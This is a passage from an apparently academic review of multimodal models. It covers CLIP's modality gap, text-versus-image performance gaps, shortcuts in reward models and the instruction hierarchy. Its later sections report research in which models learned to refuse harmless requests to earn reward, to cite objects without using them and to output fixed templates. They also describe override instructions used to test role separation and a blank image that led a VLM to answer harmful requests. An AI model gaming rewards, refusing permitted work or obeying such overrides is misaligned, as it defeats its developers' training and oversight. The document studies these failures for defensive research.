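The loss falls as each image moves closer to its own caption relative to the other captions in the batch. A second term does the same for each caption and the images in the batch. A lower temperature, τ, makes the loss penalise small ranking errors more heavily, and CLIP's final value was low, at 0.01.

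Ideally, each image would end up at the same point as its caption. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that CLIP's images and captions instead formed two separate clusters. They defined the gap vector as the difference between the two means:

g = mean(x) − mean(y)

The modality gap in CLIP had a length of 0.82, on a sphere with a radius of 1. Similar gaps appeared in models trained on videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

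A simplified example shows why this loss barely penalizes a gap. Suppose every image embedding has the value 0.4 along one direction, every text embedding has −0.4, and the other directions hold all the information about content. Every image–text dot product includes the same constant, 0.4 × (−0.4) = −0.16, which cancels because the loss depends only on differences between dot products. The gap affects the loss only by leaving slightly less room for content in vectors of length 1.

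### Disputed causes

Liang and colleagues proposed two causes of the gap. One is that an untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In a randomly initialised image network, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Different random weights produce different cones, so the embeddings from CLIP's two encoders start far apart.

The other cause is that the loss preserves the separation. Shifting CLIP's embeddings towards each other raised the loss, although at higher temperatures it lowered it. In a model that started with a gap of 0.04, the gap grew to 0.75 during training, while an ordinary model's gap went from 1.19 to 1.30. The starting position therefore affected the size of the gap, but training could create one even when there was almost none at the start.

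Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, also removed the difference in modality by giving two encoders identical starting weights and training them on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. The two clusters ended up 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01, but only 0.07 apart at 0.09. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) had already proposed the name "contrastive gap", arguing that the training method causes the separation.

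Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, varied how much the captions described and identified an imbalance of information as the main cause of the gap. A caption mentions only a few of the things in a photograph, and the image encoder cannot predict which ones. The digits experiment shows that a gap can form without this imbalance, since both encoders received equally informative inputs. But the accounts all involve imperfect matching. Liang and colleagues could reproduce the loss's resistance to closing the gap only when some images lay closer to the wrong caption, and Mager and colleagues' theory assumes that some matching errors are unavoidable. At low temperatures, such errors add heavily to the loss, and squeezing all the similarity scores together reduces that penalty.

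Researchers also disagree about whether the gap comes from dimension collapse, in which embeddings use fewer dimensions than the space provides. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) argues that it does, and proves that the gap vanishes when the loss reaches its minimum, even if the embeddings form cones, unless the two modalities have collapsed into different subspaces. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) replies that collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient. In its analysis, training first flattens each modality's cluster along the direction of the gap, and then almost nothing pulls the clusters together. The two theories answer different questions, because the first describes embeddings at the lowest possible loss and the second describes where gradient descent ends up, which can be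 a solution with a gap and a loss very close to the minimum.

### The same question as text and as pixels

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the performance gap by testing seven VLMs on seven benchmarks, presenting the same content both as ordinary text and as an image. It also tested a two-pass method, in which the model first transcribes the image and then answers from its own transcript. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

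| Model | Text | Image | Image, transcribed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 |

Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell 63 points when the problems were images. It could read them, since working from its own transcripts restored its accuracy. But it wrote much less in response to images, averaging 32 characters across the study compared with 618 for text, so it was mostly giving answers without working them out. GPT-5.2 and InternVL3.5 had no gap between text and images, and transcription made GPT-5.2 much worse.

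Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on images of the problems, paired with its own correct solutions to the text versions. Its accuracy on images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. They had frozen the image encoder, so it must have been passing on enough information to solve the problems before the fine-tuning.

The size of the gap also depends on what the image looks like. Changing the font alone changed accuracy by up to 47 points, and a handwriting font lowered it the most. On questions about scientific papers, most models did better with images of the original pages than with the extracted text. Some of the reported gap therefore comes from artificial images unlike those in training.

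*TokenSwap* (2026) replaced individual words in a question with pictures. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points with one picture and by around 20 with more. Pictures take up more tokens than words, but lengthening the input in a control test changed accuracy by no more than one point.

### The same question as speech

*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared performance on written and spoken versions of reasoning problems. Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts both text and speech, scored 72.7% from text and 59.9% from speech. Most of the difference came from "web of lies" problems, which require following a chain of claims about who is telling the truth. The model scored 90% on these from text and 52% from speech, which is about the same as guessing.

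*Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces this to difficulty keeping track of which person said what. Prompting two models to start by listing the people raised their accuracy on spoken problems by 16 and 24 points. Without the web of lies problems, one of the models did slightly better on speech than on text. But other demanding tasks also widen the gap. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni's average gap grew from 3.1% on standard benchmarks to 19.7% on tasks that needed more reasoning.

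*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) suggests another cause of the gap, which is that voice assistants have to start speaking almost immediately and cannot take back a mistake. But it compares voice models with different text models, so the models differ in more than their input channel.

A model can also do better with speech than with text. On questions where tone, pauses or background sounds could matter, Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34 points higher with the recording than with text alone, although part of that gap came from differences in how it formatted its answers.

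Their study also tests whether similar representations lead to similar answers. In two of the four models, the speech and text representations became similar in the middle layers, but the later layers still favoured the correct answer to different degrees for the two inputs. Forcing the speech representations at the input layer to have the same means and standard deviations as the text ones lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 62% to 47%. Making two channels statistically alike can therefore damage the information in one of them.

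### Does closing the embedding gap change which channel a model follows?

The modality gap affects search results. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP to search collections that contained both texts and images. In the simplified example above, the gap adds 0.4² = 0.16 to a written query's similarity with a text and subtracts 0.16 from its similarity with an image. An irrelevant text can therefore rank above a relevant image.

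Li and colleagues replaced a growing share of the texts with screenshots of the same words. CLIP's score for the quality of its top ten results fell from 0.22 with no screenshots to 0.02 with 99% screenshots, because the few remaining texts ranked highest. With 100% screenshots, the score rose to 0.36. Subtracting each modality's mean from its embeddings removed most of this pattern and improved searches for documents that combined an image and a text.

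CLIP's bias here is towards candidates in the same modality as the query, not towards text in general. The bias disappears when all the candidates share one modality, as in image classification, where CLIP compares one image with several phrases. Consistent with this, Chowers and colleagues found that closing the gap left ordinary accuracy unchanged, though it made the results more stable when they added noise to the embeddings or rephrased the text.

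Closing the gap can lower accuracy. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other on ten classification datasets. Accuracy improved at first, then fell. Ignoring a final rescaling of the vectors, a shift of strength α along the gap vector g adds −α(g·t) to the score of a class whose phrase has embedding t. This can change the ranking of classes because g·t varies between them. The classes whose scores gained most tended to attract the most predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.74.

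The search result shows that an embedding gap can bias a system towards one channel, but not that the gap explains why VLMs follow false captions. A VLM that writes answers does not rank items by dot product, and its later layers could learn to compensate for a constant offset between image and text embeddings. Testing the explanation would require reducing the gap in a VLM and running the same conflict test before and after.

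The performance gap is no better evidence of single-channel reliance. When Qwen3-VL fails to solve a mathematics problem presented as an image, it has no other channel to rely on, because the problem appears only in the image.

### Reading every channel but failing to combine them

A model may also take in every channel correctly and still fail when the answer depends on all of them. *Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simple logic puzzles. For example, given the fact "Bob is curious" and the rule "Curious people are purple", a model should conclude that Bob is purple. The rules were always text, but each fact could be a sentence, a synthetic voice recording or a small diagram. The study tested four open models, with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice puzzles for each of six ways of distributing the facts across these formats.

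When a puzzle needed three facts, the models averaged 94.6% with all three as text, 82.4% with all three as audio and 73.2% with all three as diagrams. With one fact in each form, they averaged 52.0%, where guessing would give 25%. Weakness in one channel cannot easily explain this, because the models did worse on the mixed puzzles than on those that used only diagrams. Results varied widely between models, though. Baichuan-Omni scored 30% on the mixed puzzles, while Phi-4 scored 79%, almost the same as its 80% with diagrams alone.

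Extra channels helped when each contained a different fact that was enough to answer the question by itself, and accuracy then reached 98.7%. When the channels supported different answers, the models did not reliably follow the channel they handled best. Baichuan-Omni was much more accurate with text than with diagrams, but it chose the diagram's answer 49% of the time and the text's answer 34% of the time.

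Wang and colleagues conclude that the models mainly struggle to combine facts rather than to perceive them. Three of the models could identify the individual facts almost perfectly, and their accuracy rose substantially when a two-step prompt had them extract all the facts before reasoning. Making the attention in Qwen's first four layers more even also helped, while the same change in later layers had little effect.

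These follow-up experiments used puzzles with one decisive fact and irrelevant facts in the other channels, so they do not show that two-step prompting would improve the 52% result, where the model has to combine three facts. The prompt also turns everything into text, the models' strongest channel, and part of the benefit may come from that conversion. Still, the near-perfect recognition shows that a wrong answer does not necessarily mean that the model missed a channel. It may have recognized all three facts and combined them badly. Swapping one fact at a time would show whether each affected the answer.

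### Predictions for a safety rule learned in text

A model that has learned from text examples to refuse harmful requests may not refuse a harmful image if its internal representations of images and text are very different. Narrowing this gap should then help even without new safety examples. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) report evidence for this in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*. Among a handful of VLMs, those with larger gaps tended to give more unsafe answers, and penalizing the distance between image and text tokens during pretraining made models safer. The gap is therefore a plausible cause of poor safety transfer from text to images, though the penalty may also have changed the models in other ways.

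The performance gap predicts a narrower failure. A model that reasons less about images might still refuse when a photograph shows an openly harmful request, but miss a danger it has to work out, such as the result of mixing the contents of two labelled bottles.

Neither failure would prove that the model learned a text-only shortcut. Yang and colleagues point out that adding even a blank image can lead a VLM to answer a harmful written request that it would otherwise refuse. A model whose refusals depended only on the text would still refuse, so the image channel is affecting the decision. Demonstrating a text-only shortcut would require a swap test in which a harmless image is replaced with a harmful one that the model can interpret, and the model still answers.

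## Rewards that can be earned through one channel

In preference training, the training signal comes from a reward model, which can also rely on shortcuts. If the reward model neglects the image or the prompt, training on its scores does little to encourage the other model to use that input.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a number, r(x, y). The standard way to train it on preference pairs, named after Bradley and Terry, converts the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt into the probability that answer y₁ is preferred to answer y₂:

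P(y₁ preferred | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If one answer scores two points higher than the other, for example, its probability of being preferred is 88%. Training minimises −log P for the answer that was preferred, which raises its score relative to the other.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Suppose each score is the sum of f(y), which depends only on the answer, g(x), which depends only on the prompt and any image, and h(x, y), which measures how well the answer fits the prompt and image. Both answers have the same g(x), so it cancels. The image can therefore reduce the loss only through h, which requires the model to compare the answer with the image, while f can reduce the loss without the image. If preferred answers tend to be better organised, f may remove most of the error and leave little to train h.

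### Multimodal reward models that barely need the image

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *The Devil Is in the Details* by building reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open VLM. They replaced its word-prediction layer with one that outputs a single score, then trained a separate reward model on each of three public datasets. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V judged the answers. In RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in a model's answers. POVID's rejected answers are good answers with false details inserted.

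The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on new examples from the datasets they were trained on. On the other datasets they averaged 68.1%, and the model that scored 100% on POVID did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. More training data made little difference. A reward model trained on only 3,000 of VLFeedback's 79,000 questions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for one trained on the full set.

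When Li and colleagues then removed the images at test time, reward models trained with images lost an average of only 2.8 points on their own datasets. Models trained without images scored only 1.2 points below the originals, but they did badly on unfamiliar datasets.

The preferred answer was the longer one in 68% of RLHF-V pairs, but text-only accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers balanced the lengths in the test pairs. POVID suggests a subtler cue than length, because the false details often described things the question had not asked about. A reward model could therefore learn to penalise unrequested description without checking whether it was true.

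#### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

To find out how far these patterns explained the errors on unfamiliar data, Li and colleagues used a text-only reward model to divide each test set in two. S contains the pairs that the text-only model ranked correctly, and F the pairs that it got wrong. Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD) is the difference in the multimodal model's accuracy:

SFD = accuracy on S − accuracy on F

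Across the six transfers between datasets, it ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. The multimodal models therefore tended to fail on the same pairs as models that were given no image.

Even a model that uses both channels well should show some difference. On pairs in S, the wording and the picture support the same answer, while on pairs in F the model has to follow the picture despite misleading wording. Some pairs are also harder than others. SFD is therefore more useful for comparing two reward models on the same pairs than as an absolute measure of reliance on text.

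#### Giving more weight to pairs that text cannot settle

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose trains a text-only reward model alongside the multimodal one. If L is the multimodal model's loss on a pair and Lₜ the text-only model's loss, the multimodal model trains on that pair with weight

Lₜ / (L + Lₜ)

Suppose L is 0.5. The weight is 0.8 if the text-only model's loss on the pair is 2.0, but only 0.09 if that loss is 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that are hard to judge from the text alone. Developers discard the text-only model after training, so the final reward model takes no extra compute to run.

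Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. SFD fell in all six transfers. The gain on unfamiliar datasets was 6.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter model, 6.8 for the 4-billion and 10.4 for the 8-billion, so larger models benefited at least as much.

The reward models also picked the best of 64 answers written by InternVL2-8B, and GPT-4o graded the chosen answer. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of helpfulness, unselected answers scored 73.3. Selection by the standard POVID reward model lowered the score to 69.6, while selection by the reweighted version raised it to 73.8. Reweighting improved the result in all nine combinations of training data and benchmark.

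When a reward model writes an analysis before scoring, its score can depend too heavily on that analysis and too little on its other inputs. *Think, then Score*, a 2026 study of video reward models, used random masking in training to prevent this. It reports that attention then covered both the video and the analysis, and that scoring improved.

### Reward models that neglect the prompt

The same problem can arise when all the input is text. A reward model might prefer a polished answer to a plain one whatever the user asked. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested this with QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model. They kept each pair of answers but replaced the prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps between the two answers' scores stayed centred on their original values.

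Mao and colleagues divide the reward into a prompt-related part, r₁(x, y), and a prompt-free part, r₂(y). For a pair of answers, let Δr be the full reward gap and Δr₂ the prompt-free gap. They choose Δr₂ so that the remainder favours neither answer on average over the prompts that could have produced the pair:

E[σ(Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δr₂(y₁, y₂))] = ½

Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and one answer scores 3 points higher than another under the first prompt but 1 point lower under the second. The prompt-free gap is 1, and the prompt-related gaps are +2 and −2, so the prompt determines which answer scores higher. If the answer led by 3.0 and 2.6 points, the prompt-free gap would be 2.8 and the prompt would hardly matter. A simple numerical search finds Δr₂ without training another model.

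Mao and colleagues' training method first updates the reward model on pairs of responses that it scores similarly without the prompt, and returns the rest to the queue for later. This limits how much the model learns from pairs it can already separate without the prompt. They report that the method outperformed strong baselines in both generalisation and alignment.

#### Evidence that reward models do read the prompt

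The prompt-swap result is easy to overinterpret because neither answer is relevant to a random prompt, and a careful judge might still prefer the better-written one. A fairer test would use a new prompt that reverses which answer is better.

The gap between two scores also hides any change that affects both equally. Suppose two answers score 5 and 3 under their own prompt, but 1 and −1 under a wrong one. The gap is 2 in both cases, although the wrong prompt lowered each score by 4 points. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, examined the scores themselves. For one 7-billion-parameter reward model, random wrong prompts lowered scores by an average of 3.4 standard deviations, and prompts for related tasks lowered them by 1.8. Such a model's scores clearly depend on whether an answer fits its prompt, but its ranking of two relevant answers may still depend on qualities that have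 little to do with the prompt.

Bradley–Terry training also leaves the level of scores for each prompt unconstrained, because adding the same constant to both answers' scores does not change the loss. This is harmless when a developer compares answers to one prompt, but not when they select the best examples from a pool that covers many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave a small reward model a second training target, the average human rating for each prompt. The responses it selected from such a pool had ratings 0.12 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those selected by a model trained without this target. However, it was slightly less accurate at ranking answers to the same prompt (75.3% compared with 76.1%).

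A reward model that takes the prompt into account can still use it improperly. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) kept the answer fixed and changed only a demographic detail in the prompt. The reward model gave identical answers systematically higher scores when the prompt indicated a white or male person.

#### Rewarding answers that fit the prompt

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, tried to strengthen the prompt's influence directly. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from an answer, reasoning that a relevant answer reveals what the user asked. They then used the reconstruction error to adjust the reward model's loss, so that the model learns more from pairs in which the preferred answer also fits the prompt better. On RewardBench, a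 standard test of reward models, this raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%.

The decoder measures relevance rather than quality. It picked an original answer over a stylistic rewrite up to 87.7% of the time, but did no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. On safety data, a proper refusal scores as less relevant than a harmful answer, because "I can't help with that" reveals almost nothing about the request. Lu and colleagues had to switch the adjustment off when the preferred answer scored as much less relevant than the rejected one.

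### PRISM and shortcuts that can be named

PRISM, short for Preference-based Reward Invariance for Shortcut Mitigation, targets several shortcuts at once. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, begin by measuring features of each answer that might mislead a reward model. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with the user. The loss is then

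−log σ(Δr − λ₁K) + λ₂C

K is a weighted similarity between the two answers' shortcut features, close to 1 when the features match and close to 0 when they differ greatly. Subtracting K requires a larger reward gap between answers that length or tone cannot separate. C is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each feature within a training batch, so it penalises a reward that rises and falls with length. The first adjustment is small because its weight, λ₁, never exceeded 0.1. For two answers with equal scores, the adjustment raises the size of the gradient from 0.50 to at most 0.525.

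With Llama 3 8B as the base model, PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for ordinary Bradley–Terry training and 87.0% for the best competing method. On RM-Bench, which varies style and makes subtle changes to content, it scored 71.0%, which was 0.9 points above the next best model. Its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, whereas the ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length.

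With PRISM, the developer has to name the shortcuts in advance, and a named feature may sometimes be a legitimate reason to prefer an answer. The features that Ye and colleagues extracted included helpfulness, which a reward model should reward. PRISM also removes only certain cues in the answer, so the reward model could replace them with others and still ignore the prompt and the image. Li and colleagues' reweighting needs no list of cues, because the text-only model identifies them, but the developer still has to name the channel they come from.

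### What reinforcement learning does with a flawed reward

During training, a model can learn to exploit reward errors far more often than those errors appear in the original data. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in a controlled setting with Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model received an image and a request, and had to answer benign requests and refuse risky ones. For ambiguous requests, the reference response was an answer with a brief safety note.

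The researchers used automatic rewards instead of a trained reward model. The simplest, R1, knew each request's risk label but checked only whether the response contained a refusal phrase:

| Request | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The basic training set had 415 benign and 234 risky requests. Ignoring small adjustments for length and repetition, a model that refused everything would earn an average reward of +0.12, and one that answered everything would earn −0.12. Correct decisions would earn 2.04, but require judging the image and request together. In the version with 260 ambiguous requests, refusing everything would earn 0.72 and answering everything about zero. The reward therefore made blanket refusal an attractive policy to learn first.

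R2 weakened the incentive to refuse and added credit for using words from a reference answer. R3 also gave credit for mentioning items on a prepared list of each image's contents, and penalised words found in neither that list nor the reference answer.

Yao and colleagues describe three kinds of hacking, which can occur together. In decision hacking, the model refuses harmless requests because refusing earns reward. In evidence hacking, it mentions objects to earn reward for visual evidence but doesn't base its answer on them. In reward-form hacking, it produces the same high-scoring template whatever the input. Decision hacking can be a form of single-channel reliance, if the wording of a request triggers a refusal that the image should have prevented. A fixed template is a more extreme failure, because it uses neither the text nor the image.

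#### Measuring the damage

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the responses using the image, the risk label and a reference answer. Let y_RL be a model's response after reinforcement learning and y_SFT its response before, when it had only been fine-tuned on demonstrations. The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of later responses that the judge labelled as hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) is the same share among cases in which the training reward had risen:

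RHR = P(y_RL is hacking)

NRFR = P(y_RL is hacking | r(y_RL) > r(y_SFT))

The judge also gave both responses a quality score, s, from 0 to 10. The reward–oracle gap (ROG) is the average change in quality, and the worse rate is the share of cases in which quality fell:

ROG = mean(s_RL − s_SFT)

worse rate = P(s_RL < s_SFT)

Despite its name, the reward–oracle gap does not include the training reward. A negative value means that responses got worse on average.

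Yao and colleagues found that NRFR exceeded RHR in several settings and concluded that reinforcement learning was creating new failures. The comparison shows that the reward favoured hacking, but NRFR does not depend on whether the earlier response was also hacking. If a model replaced a long needless refusal with a short one and earned a higher reward, this would count as a newly rewarded failure. The change in quality is better evidence that training caused harm, because it compares the two responses directly.

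#### Larger models and better rewards

The table gives the reward hacking rate, in per cent, on the test set without ambiguous requests.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: refusal or answer only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| R2: adds reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| R3: adds keywords from the image | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked less, but R1 still lowered the largest model's average response quality by 0.64 points and made 54.9% of its responses worse than before reinforcement learning. R2 raised average quality at every model size, though 26.4% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses still got worse. Ambiguous requests increased hacking, raising the smallest model's rate under R1 to 48.1%.

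R3 produced more hacking than R2 at all four sizes, although it used more information about the image. The differences were only 2 to 3 points on 320 test cases, so the consistent direction is more persuasive than any single result. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to how easy it is to mention objects without reasoning about them. When they used a VLM to judge visual grounding in a separate task with charts, the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They credit the more reliable checker, but the task also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the checker's effect.

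They also compared training algorithms under a reward that depended on neither channel. It gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and took away a point for most other responses. With GRPO, which reinforces responses that score above the average for the same prompt, 48 to 53% of responses were hacking. With RLOO, a similar method, the figure was 67 to 68%. GRPO also increased the reward most slowly, so its lower rate may be partly because it was slower to learn what earned points.

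The models and the judge all came from the same family. A judge from another family, or human reviewers, might count different responses as hacking.

### A medical model that scored higher but responded less to images

Rewards for correct final answers avoid the crude incentives of R1, but they may still weaken a model's use of images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on medical questions: the original, one trained by reinforcement learning on text-only questions, and one trained on questions with images. It used 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and paired each question separately with its real image, a plain grey image and a random image from the same benchmark.

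Image sensitivity is the share of answers that change when a random image replaces the real one, whether or not the answers are correct. The visual reliance score is the drop in accuracy caused by the same replacement.

| Version | Accuracy | Image sensitivity | Visual reliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 48.2% | 12.7 points |
| Trained on text only | 56.2% | 50.0% | 10.5 points |
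| Trained with images | 58.8% | 39.8% | 10.0 points |

The most accurate version responded least to a change of image. It answered only nine more of the 400 questions correctly than the original, which could easily be chance. The fall in image sensitivity, about 34 answers, is harder to attribute to chance.

However, lower sensitivity is not necessarily worse. An answer should stay the same if both scans call for "yes", and an uncertain model may change its answers erratically. On the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, replacing the image with a random one changed 43% of the original model's answers and lowered its accuracy by 9 points. The same test changed 29% of the image-trained version's answers but lowered its accuracy by 17 points. This version may have become less erratic and used the image well on fewer questions, rather than ignoring it more.

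The results on PMC-VQA are stronger evidence of a shortcut. The image-trained version was trained on this dataset, and its accuracy there rose from 50% to 57% with the correct images, but from 25% to 44% with random images and from 29% to 48% with grey ones. During training, it evidently picked up patterns in the questions and answer options that work without the correct image. The text-only version was trained on a different dataset, so its higher sensitivity doesn't prove that training without images protects a model's use of them.

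On PathVQA, a set of microscopy questions, the text-trained version scored 65% with random images and 56% with the correct ones. This result is too uncertain to support a strong conclusion, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

The written explanations did not reliably show what determined the answers. In the image-trained version, 70% of responses included specific claims about the image's contents. In 61% of those cases, the final answer stayed the same when the image was replaced with a random one.

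### Why checking final answers better is not enough

Better checking of final answers reduces these failures, as the lower hacking rates under R2 show, by catching wrong answers from shortcuts that the reward would otherwise accept. But even a perfect check would not remove them all. As Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* points out about the medical experiment, a reward for correctness alone cannot distinguish a correct answer based on the image from one based on the text.

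Suppose a model could answer 80 of 100 questions by studying the image, and 60 of those 80 from the wording alone. A perfect checker rewards both methods equally on the 60 questions, so studying the image earns more reward only on the other 20. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question. If the model gets every attempt right from the wording, every attempt's reward equals the average and the question produces no further push towards using the image. This is why a model trained with grey canvases in place of geometry diagrams could gain so much from correct-answer rewards.

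Rewarding explanations that cite visual evidence would not reliably solve this either. Moll, Graf and colleagues found in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* that answer accuracy and explanation quality do not always go together, and that text cues shifted explanations more than visual cues did.

A more direct approach is to change the input during training, for instance with paired pictures like those in VQA v2. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the medical experiment, proposes contrastive training with "hard negatives", wrong examples chosen because they are easy to confuse with the right ones.

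*SIVA-RL* (2026) instead builds the comparison into reinforcement learning. It measures how often the model succeeds with the original image and with an altered one. If success drops sharply, the pair of images is used to train the model to be sensitive to the change. If success barely drops, the pair is used to train it to keep its answer stable. Both kinds of pair matter because rewarding sensitivity alone could teach a model to change its answer whenever any pixels changed. The method still depends on what the model can already do. If the model answers correctly from the text with both images, the method treats the pair as one where the answer should stay the same, even if a doctor would need the scan.

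## How models tell the system prompt from the user turn

A chatbot can receive instructions from the operator's system prompt, the user's messages, or a tool, such as a web search that returns a page containing commands. Developers want the model to weigh each instruction by the role it comes from. In experiments, models have often used other cues, such as how close an instruction is to the start of the text. These cues match the role during training but may not match it when the model is in use.

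### Role markers and the instruction hierarchy

Meta's Llama 3 models receive all messages as a single sequence of tokens. Each message begins with a header that names its role between two special tokens, and ends with an end-of-turn token. The model has to learn from training what the header means, because nothing in the network's design forces it to give more weight to words that follow a "system" header.

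In an influential OpenAI paper, *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often gave the operator's text the same priority as text from strangers. They proposed ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. Under this ranking, a model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that is compatible with the higher ones, such as a customer's request that a car-sales bot speak Spanish.

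OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the current ranking as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting from the top. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not

If the system prompt requires English and the user asks for fewer than 50 words, both instructions apply because a response can satisfy both. If the user asks for French, the instructions conflict and the system prompt takes priority. This priority depends on each message's role, not on its position, length or subject.

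Wallace and colleagues built two kinds of training examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts, placed the parts in different roles, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For most conflicting instructions, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo became much better at resisting attempts to override its system prompt, including some kinds absent from training.

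But in data like these, the system prompt also comes first, usually defines the task, and never contains the override attempt. A model that used any of these features could score as well as one that used the role markers.

### A model that refused whoever gave the order

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, give two possible explanations for such improvements: the model may have learned to distinguish the roles, or it may have learned to recognise override attempts by their wording. The usual tests can't be used to determine which is right, because the attempts always appear in the user's message in both training and testing.

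Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data that followed the OpenAI approach, then tested it with an instruction to disregard its restrictions, placed in one of two positions. Each system prompt set a restriction, such as forbidding a financial bot to recommend specific investments, and each user message asked for what was forbidden. In one version, the instruction to disregard the restrictions was in the user message. In the other, the same sentence came at the end of the system prompt, where it had the operator's authority.

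The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the override was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt. The original model had refused 100% and 74% of the time. How a model should respond to a system prompt that states a restriction and then cancels it is debatable, and even the original model usually refused. But moving the override from the user's message to the system prompt lowered the original model's refusal rate by 26 points and the fine-tuned model's by less than one. Training meant to teach the hierarchy had made the model less sensitive to roles, and a test with overrides only in the user's message would not have shown this.

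### Task type and distance from the start

To study how models learn roles, Wang and colleagues built about 2,300 training examples that contained no attacks. In each, the system prompt set a task, and the user's message could be either input for that task or a separate request. For example, the system prompt asked the model to classify questions as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?" The correct output was "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these examples and tested it as an assistant that guards a password.

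The model resisted far more attempts to bypass it than before, but some of its errors had a pattern. It obeyed a user who asked for a grammar check, which resembled tasks given in system prompts during training. Wang and colleagues then swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message. The outputs stayed largely the same, though they would have changed if the model had followed the role markers, so it was identifying the instruction by the type of task.

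The remedy was to add swapped examples to the training data, with target responses that ignored whatever was now in the user's message, so that the type of task no longer predicted the role.

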